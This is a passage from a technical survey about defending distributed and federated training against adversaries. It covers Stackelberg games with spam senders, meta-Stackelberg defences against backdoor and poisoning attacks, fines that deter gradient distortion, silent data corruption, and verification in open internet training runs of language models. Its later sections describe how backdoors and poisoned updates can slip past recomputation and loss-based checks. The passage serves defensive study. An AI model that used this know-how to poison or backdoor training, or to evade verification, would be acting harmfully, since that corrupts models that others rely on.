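If both sides choose at the same time, the learner picks A, which gives two fewer errors than B whichever node is corrupted. The attacker therefore corrupts node 1, and the learner makes 10 errors. If the learner commits to B first, the attacker corrupts node 2, and the learner makes only 6 errors. The commitment must be binding, because the learner would like to switch back to A once the attacker has settled on node 2, and an attacker who expected this would choose node 1.

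The leader can also commit to a random choice, in which case, as *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) explains, the follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn. If the learner uses B slightly more than half the time, node 1 yields slightly less than 3 on average, so the attacker still chooses node 2 and the learner makes about 5 errors.

All this depends on the learner knowing the attacker's profits correctly. Against an attacker who simply wants errors, committing to B leads to 12 errors instead of 10. An attacker can also hide what he wants. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, study leaders who infer the follower's payoffs from his responses. They show that in various settings the follower can always compute which false payoffs to imitate to get the best possible result for himself, or close to it. In the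 example, the attacker could corrupt node 1 every time while the learner experiments. The learner would conclude that B does not deter him and settle on A. The attacker would then earn 5 instead of 3.

### Spam filters that expect a reply

Brückner and Scheffer applied this idea to spam in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). The learner commits to a filter, and the senders then rewrite their future messages to get past it. Zhang and Zhu's attacker, by contrast, alters the training data.

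A sender weighs the benefit of a lower spam score against the cost of changing the message. If the benefit is proportional to the drop in score, and the cost is $\rho/2$ times the squared size of the change, the best response is to change each message $x$ to $x-w/\rho$. This lowers every score by $\|w\|^2/\rho$. With $w=(1,2)$ and $\rho=10$, scores fall by 0.5, so the filter must give spam a score of 1.5 beforehand for it to score 1 afterwards. A filter with an unpenalised offset could do this by raising the offset by 0.5 and otherwise training as usual.

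The game becomes more useful when senders gain little from changing messages that already score low. Brückner and Scheffer model this with the loss $\ln(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is the score. In one of their solutions, senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one.

The learner's problem is hard because evaluating any filter requires solving the sender's problem first. Brückner and Scheffer replace the sender's problem with the condition that the derivative of his objective is zero. Standard software can then find a solution, though possibly only a local optimum. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) speeds up the computation by restricting both players to squared losses.

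Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old messages from each of four collections and tested them on 80 batches of later mail. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine on 69 batches and worse on 6. It beat a Stackelberg filter built on the assumption that senders wanted to maximise the learner's loss on 48 batches and lost on 9. Against a filter based on simultaneous moves, it won on only 16 and lost on 14. In these tests, the assumption about what senders want seems to have mattered more than the order of moves. But the senders had never seen any of the filters, so the tests show how well each filter handled changes in spam over time, not how well it handled senders' reactions to it.

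The simultaneous model has stricter requirements than the Stackelberg model, which needs only a sender who responds rationally to the filter he sees. Brückner and Scheffer advise using the simultaneous model only if the equilibrium is unique, the sender also plays his equilibrium strategy, and he knows nothing about the filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives conditions for uniqueness.

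### Training a defender against simulated attackers

Training with a server is often called federated learning, and the nodes are called clients. An attacker can change tactics from round to round, and the defender usually does not know what kind of attack to expect. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) modeled this as a repeated game with the defender as leader. Li, Li and colleagues, including Quanyan Zhu, who co-authored the support vector machine game, developed the method further in *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024).

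The game has these parts:

- **State.** The shared model at the start of the round.
- **Defender's action.** An aggregation rule and a treatment of the finished model, such as limiting the output of its neurons. Three numbers control both.
- **Attacker's action.** The updates that all malicious clients send.
- **Rewards.** The defender wants a low loss after the final treatment. The attacker wants a high loss, a working backdoor or both.
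- **Attack type.** The attacker's aim, method and settings, which the defender does not know.

Because each round starts from the model the last one produced, an attacker can plan damage many rounds ahead. Li and colleagues simulate such attackers with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error.

A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium gives the defender the fixed strategy with the best average result over all attack types, assuming that each type responds as well as it can. Li and colleagues instead look for a strategy that works well after it has adapted to the attack at hand. If $\theta$ holds the strategy's parameters and $J_D$ is the defender's total reward, the defender solves

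$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\xi,\tau}\Bigl[J_D\bigl(\theta+\eta\,\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\ \phi^*_\xi,\ \xi\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\xi$ is the attack type, $\tau$ a record of play against it, $\eta$ a step size and $\phi^*_\xi$ the attacker's best response to the adapted strategy. They call the solution a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium.

Suppose the best setting of a defence is 0 against one attack and 10 against another, and the loss is the squared distance from the best setting. If both attacks are equally likely, the best fixed setting is 5, which gives a loss of 25 against either. A defender who starts at 5 and takes one gradient step with $\eta=0.4$ moves to 1 against the first attack or 9 against the second, and the loss falls to 1.

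The server trains its strategy before the real training begins. It holds a small sample of the clients' data, 100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, and uses a generative model to produce more. During real training, it adapts the strategy over the first 50 or 100 rounds.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler version, which prepares only for attackers with fixed methods, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. In the single attacks, 5 to 20 of the clients were malicious. Each cell gives the average accuracy on ordinary images, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. With ten classes, chance alone would give a backdoor rate of about 10%.

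| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Adaptive defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 70.9 / 10.8 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 13.7 / 3.1 | 65.4 / 11.7 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| Backdoor | 71.4 / 100 | 70.3 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| Backdoor with its trigger split among clients | 70.1 / 78.2 | 69.0 / 77.4 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
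| Split backdoor and model poisoning together | 11.2 / 18.2 | 64.4 / 73.1 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

FLTrust checks updates against the server's own data, and NeuroClip limits neurons' outputs after training. The adaptive defence lost little accuracy when there was no attack and did especially well against the mixed attack, which defeated the other defences. However, its preparation had covered all the individual attacks in the table. The figures for FLTrust with NeuroClip are identical to four digits with no attack and with the simple backdoor, which may be a copying error.

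In other tests, the full version prepared only against attackers trained by reinforcement learning. It adapted quickly to a poisoning method it had not seen and did only slightly worse than a version that had seen it. It was less effective against backdoors, which still worked nearly half the time at the end of training when the server did not know the trigger. The defence improved when the server reconstructed clients' data from their updates. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructions to protect privacy, but federated learning is meant to keep those data away from the server.

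They prove that their algorithm approaches a point where neither side gains much from a small change of strategy. Among other conditions, the proof requires one side's reward to rise in exact proportion to the fall in the other's. Backdoor attacks don't meet this condition because they can succeed completely without reducing ordinary accuracy (see the third row of the table). A separate result gives an upper limit on the loss of performance against an unseen attack, but the limit is useful only if that attack behaves much like the ones used in preparation.

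### Competitors who distort their updates

Some participants want a good model for themselves and a bad one for their competitors. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that each send an estimate of some average to a server, which returns the mean of these estimates. A firm's reward is its competitors' average squared error minus $\lambda$ times its own squared error.

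Each firm can add random noise to its message and then subtract the effect of that noise from the server's answer. Its competitors cannot, because they do not know the noise. With ten firms, noise of average squared size $\alpha^2$ adds $\alpha^2/100$ to each competitor's squared error and nothing to the sender's. As long as the competitors give the server's answer any weight, a firm always gains by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium with finite distortion.

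Their remedy is a fine of $C$ times the squared distance between a firm's message and the mean. The server shares each firm's fine equally among the others, so the payments add up to zero. For a firm that adds noise while nine others are honest, the expected fine rises by $0.81C\alpha^2$, but the firm gets back $0.01C\alpha^2$ because its noise also moves the mean away from the others. The net cost is $0.8C\alpha^2$, which exceeds the gain if $C>1/80$. For $N$ firms, the condition is

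$$C>\frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}.$$

No fine works with two firms, because both are always equally far from the mean and their payments cancel.

If payments are not possible, the server can return a noisier answer to firms whose messages look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found an error in their theorem about this version while using a language model to help formalise the proof. A firm that ignores the server's answer is unaffected by this punishment and can add unlimited noise. The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every firm gives the answer at least some weight.

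Fines also work over many rounds of gradient descent. For smooth, strongly convex losses, a large enough $C$ makes the amount of noise that is best for each firm as small as desired, and the model converges nearly as fast as it would if every firm were honest. This result covers only random noise whose size each firm fixes in advance, not a steady push in one direction.

Dorner and colleagues tested fines on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, treating each writer as a client and letting a third of them add noise. Without fines, noise raised the loss, which was what these clients wanted. With large enough fines, they did best by adding almost no noise. When the server used the median instead of the mean, clients could still do as much damage by adding more noise, so they still benefited from adding it.

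Honest participants with unusual data can also be far from the mean and may have to pay. In the handwriting test with no noise, 90% of writers paid less than 0.006 on average, even when the fine was set high. By comparison, strong noise raised the loss by 0.042. Dorner and colleagues still recommend the scheme only for firms with similar data, because individuals could face large payments through bad luck and people with rare kinds of data might stay away.

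### Payments between neighbours

A participant may also distort its updates to pull the model towards its own data. In the earlier example, nodes with the losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$ settle at $w = 3$. If the second node triples its gradients, they settle at $w = 4$. The second node's loss falls from 4 to 1, while the average loss rises from 4 to 5.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, discourage this without a server. After each round, every pair of neighbours calculates

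$$\Delta_i=\|\theta_{i,t+1}-2\theta_{i,t}+\theta_{i,t-1}\|^2$$

for both of them, where $\theta_{i,t}$ holds node $i$'s parameters in round $t$. This measures how abruptly a node's parameters change course. The node with the larger value pays the other $C_t$ times the difference. If one node's last three values are 2, 3 and 5, and its neighbour's are 2, 3 and 4, the first has $\Delta=1$ and the second has $\Delta=0$, so the first pays $C_t$. Both nodes already have all these numbers, so neither can misstate the amount.

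For convex losses, the nodes converge to the exact optimum even if some of them distort their gradients when they gain from it. If the other nodes are honest, the total a node can gain by distorting its gradients stays finite however long training lasts. To set $C_t$, the designer needs an upper limit on how strongly participants' rewards depend on the model. Chen and Wang consider only nodes that enlarge their gradients or add noise. They exclude malicious nodes and concede that one might even earn money by always sending very small gradients.

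Other schemes pay for honest work rather than punishing distortion. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a client's reports against those of other clients. It assumes clients care only about their expected payment minus the cost of effort. *MURIM* (2025) bases rewards on reputation, which depends partly on whether a client's privacy settings, reported computing resources and behaviour in training are consistent.

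### Assumed motives and assumed numbers

Equilibrium analysis can apply to a network in which every participant is self-interested. In Dorner and colleagues' game, all ten firms would harm the others if they gained from it, yet the error at the honest equilibrium shrinks as more firms join. Yin and colleagues' error bound for Byzantine nodes contains a term that does not shrink as nodes are added if the share of bad nodes stays the same. The firms do better because a fine deters them from harming each other, whereas a Byzantine node would ignore it.

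The fine can fail if the model misjudges a firm's motives. Suppose one of the ten firms values harm to its competitors $k$ times as much as the model assumes. Its gain from noise is then $0.01k\alpha^2$, while the net fine is still $0.8C\alpha^2$. With $C=0.05$, honesty is best for any $k$ below 4. Above 4, the firm's net gain rises with the amount of noise, so it adds as much as it can. The designer therefore needs an upper bound on $k$, just as a trimmed mean requires an upper bound on the number of bad nodes.

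A Nash equilibrium also rules out only gains from one participant changing strategy alone. With $C=0.05$, no single firm gains by distorting its message. But suppose two firms add the same random shift $b$ and both correct for it afterwards. The mean moves by $0.2b$, and each of the two firms gains about $0.036b^2$ from its competitors' errors but pays a net fine of about $0.027b^2$. Deterring the pair would require $C$ above about 0.067. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to withstand small coalitions but do not prove it. A worst-case theorem for $f=2$ covers any two cooperating nodes, whatever their goals and knowledge, but gives no guarantee if a third joins them.

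The two approaches can be combined, so that a robust rule limits the harm from participants who ignore fines, and fines restrain the rest. Dorner and colleagues found that fines based on distance from the median still made adding noise unprofitable when the server aggregated by the median. They tested this only with clients that add random noise, not with Byzantine clients.

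## Faulty chips and untrusted participants in real training runs, 2021 to 2026

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers decided which nodes were bad and what they would do. In real training runs, processors miscalculate by accident, and this can happen even in a data centre where one company owns every machine. Participants may also cheat, but this is mainly a concern in runs that accept computing power from strangers. Several such runs took place over the internet in 2025 and 2026.

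### Wrong results without an error message

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the cases seen in large training runs usually come from hardware defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. A chip can therefore pass a test and still miscalculate later.

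The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store a number such as 0.5 as a string of bits, some for its digits and others for its exponent, which sets its size. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 gives about 0.50000006, which is harmless. Flipping the first exponent bit gives about $1.7\times10^{38}$, which would ruin any plain average that included it.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that hardware faults can cause brief jumps in the loss, invalid values that spread through the model, or lasting changes to the parameters. The lasting changes can be hard to notice. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, the training loss stayed similar while the parameters drifted from their correct values.

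Faults that stop training are easier to count. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite figures for Llama 3 405B, a language model trained on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). Training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and most of the interruptions came from GPU or memory faults. That is roughly one interruption for every six years of work by a single GPU. The figure does not show how often a GPU returned a wrong number and training continued.

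To handle silent errors, Altenbernd and colleagues flag potentially harmful updates and recompute the latest training step, which limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) recompute only the most vulnerable part of the calculation. They injected faults into two small language models and found that errors made while the model processed its input did lasting damage mainly in the steps that determine which words influence one another. Recomputing those steps, along with monitoring and rescaling other values, kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

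Recomputation can also identify the faulty machine. If two machines start from the same parameters and examples but get different results, at least one is wrong, and repeating the computation on a third can show which. The impossibility result for three generals does not apply, because a trusted operator sees all the results directly. But the machines must do the arithmetic exactly the same way, or rounding alone will produce differences.

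This comparison cannot reveal a fault that all the machines share. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) saw training collapse at a late stage when they used a tool that speeds up code. They suspected that the tool had generated one faulty routine, which could cause the same error on every machine that ran it.

### Random checks and bans

Recomputation also works against deliberate cheating if cheats cannot predict which results others will check. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built a training protocol on this idea. It needs no trusted server, but it assumes that fewer than half of the peers are malicious, that every peer can reach every other, and that all of them have the full training set. Publicly known random numbers determine which examples each peer uses, so anyone can recompute anyone else's gradient. Each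 step works as follows:

1. Each peer calculates its gradient, divides it into as many parts as there are peers, and publishes a hash of each part. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, so the peer cannot alter its gradient later without detection.
2. Each peer collects one part of the gradient from everyone, combines the versions by centred clipping and sends back the result.
3. The peers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or control. It selects some peers as validators and assigns each of them another peer to check.
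4. Each validator recomputes the other peer's gradient instead of calculating a new one of its own. If the hashes do not match, it makes an accusation.
5. All peers repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the accused if the accusation is correct and the accuser if it is false.

A peer could also cheat in the second step by returning a false result. At the correct result of centred clipping, the clipped differences add up to zero. Suppose four peers send 1, 2, 3 and 50, and the clipping radius is 3. The correct result is 3, where the clipped differences are $-2$, $-1$, 0 and 3. If the peer returned 4 instead, the clipped differences would be $-3$, $-2$, $-1$ and 3, which add up to $-3$. For vectors, each peer publishes only the component of its clipped difference along a random direction, so the extra messages stay small however large the model is. Everyone then checks that these numbers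 add up to zero.

In the main test, 16 peers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and seven of them turned malicious after 1,000 steps. With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except the small-deviation attack of Baruch and colleagues, which required two validators. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With one validator and all seven attackers still present, a single peer's attack has about a 1 in 27 chance of being checked by an honest peer. An attacker who cheats less often lasts longer but makes no more attacks on average.

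Two validators among 16 peers use an eighth of the computing power. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by about 0.6 points, while weak clipping did not lower it.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines, again with seven attackers. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining would have taken. They left out the small-deviation attack here because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange of gradients in every step.

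The basic protocol has a fixed list of peers. To let others join later, Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers compute gradients correctly over many consecutive steps before their work counts. An attacker with little computing power then gains little by creating many fake peers.

### Who could join the public runs

Some earlier internet training runs, such as INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an open run that produced the language model Templar-1B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a similar system for a much larger model. The following details come from the projects' own reports:

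| Run | What outsiders did | Who could join | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B (2025) | Computed updates | Anyone | Each update's effect on the loss |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Generated answers for training | Anyone with compatible hardware | Recomputation of a random sample |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Computed updates | Anyone, but with at least eight high-end GPUs expected | Each update's effect on the loss |
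| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Trained the middle layers | Up to about 60 nodes at a time, with a permitted GPU and a fast connection | Hardware and software at entry |

In Templar-1B, a validator applied five participants' updates separately in each round and measured how much each lowered the loss on a few examples. The 15 participants with the best scores over time contributed to the model. Good updates earned tokens with monetary value, which gave participants a reason to copy one another, so the system assigned each participant different examples and checked whether the update lowered the loss more on those than on random ones. It also scaled all updates to the same length so that no participant could dominate by sending huge numbers.

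In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run, outsiders' computers generated answers to mathematics and coding problems, and a trusted cluster trained the model on those answers. Each answer came with a compact record of the model's internal values, which trusted validators could recompute to detect a different or altered model. Other checks targeted answers cut short to save work, text generated by a model that needed less computing power, and participants who chose easy problems. Participants whose files were rejected faced a financial penalty and removal from the run.

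The Agora run that trained Pluralis-8B relied more on entry checks. The operator verified that each new node ran an unmodified copy of the software, and kept the first and last layers on its own machines. Those machines also combined the nodes' parameters, using what Avraham and colleagues describe as a weighted average. A single false vector can control such an average, so the entry check was important. They acknowledge that the operator had no direct way to confirm that an admitted node was doing its work.

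### What the runs reported about cheating

The four reports give no usable rate of cheating. Lidin and colleagues say that scaling the updates in Templar-1B greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers, but they don't report how many such peers there were or how large the reduction was. They also warn that some malicious behaviour could escape the scoring, and that a bad update could do harm before the participant's score fell.

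Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's training run had an average of 24.4 active participants per round, of whom 16.9 contributed to the model. The other 7.5 were not necessarily cheating. The system accepted at most 20 contributions per round, so on average it would have left out at least 4.4 participants even if everyone had been honest. Others may have sent poor updates or failed a check for innocent reasons.

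Pluralis-8B received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and rejected 99.98% of them. In 89% of the rejections, the run was full. Fewer than 0.5% were in a category that included outdated or modified software, unreachable machines and invalid access codes. One computer could send thousands of requests, so even an exact count of requests from modified software would not measure how many people tried to cheat.

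The same run provides better evidence about crashes and departures. Over 40 days, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The loss rose briefly when many left at once, but recovered within a few thousand steps. It stayed slightly above that of a shorter comparison run on a dedicated cluster.

### Recomputing work or filtering results

Recomputation tests whether a participant did the prescribed calculation, whereas filtering looks only at the result. They have different costs and weaknesses:

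| | Recomputing a sample | Testing the effect on the loss | Robust averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An eighth of the computing power in the 16-peer test with two validators | Trial runs on a few examples | Little computing, but sometimes accuracy |
| Catches | Wrong calculations, including chip errors | Updates that raise the loss | Updates far from the others |
| Can miss | Poisoned training data | Backdoors that leave the loss unchanged | Small deviations that add up |
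| Relies on | Shared data and honest checkers | An honest validator with clean examples | An honest majority with similar data |

Recomputing a gradient takes about as much work as calculating it the first time, but checking generated text is much faster than generating it. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that their validators could check answers up to 100 times faster than participants generated them, and that creating the record slowed participants by about 1%. *VeriLLM* (2025) claims an overhead of about 1% for verifying text generation without relying on a trusted majority.

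Sometimes a participant improves on the prescribed calculation, for instance by using more training examples than required. An exact recomputation would reject this work, while a test of its effect on the loss would reward it. During the first half of the Templar-1B run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional comparison run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that participants were doing extra work.

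When a model is split across machines, a checker can examine one part without running the whole model. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes trusted verifier nodes placed between the parts. In experiments, the verifiers achieved an F1 score above 90%, a measure that falls if they miss attackers or accuse honest nodes. Like the validators in INTELLECT-2, these verifiers must be trusted, whereas Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol needs no trusted party.

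None of this would help much against the attack in Zhang and Zhu's support vector machine game. Recomputing a gradient from poisoned data gives the same poisoned gradient, so it would pass the check. Hospitals that keep their records private could not use Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, because it requires every participant to have all the data.

### Attacks that nobody detected

A run with few rejected updates may have had few attackers or weak checks. Covenant-72B scored close to centrally trained models of similar size on standard tests, but such scores do not rule out a successful attack, because a backdoor can leave them almost unchanged.

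Which attacks occur may also depend on why people join. Someone who wants to earn tokens gains by copying updates or skipping work, and many of the checks target this behaviour. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to do all the required work. A run that attracted only people cheating for tokens would not show how well its checks work against backdoors.

Operators could estimate how often their checks miss known kinds of false updates by planting some themselves. If the checks caught 45 of 50 planted updates, they would probably catch most similar ones from real participants, but the test would not measure how well the checks handle attacks the operators had not thought of.
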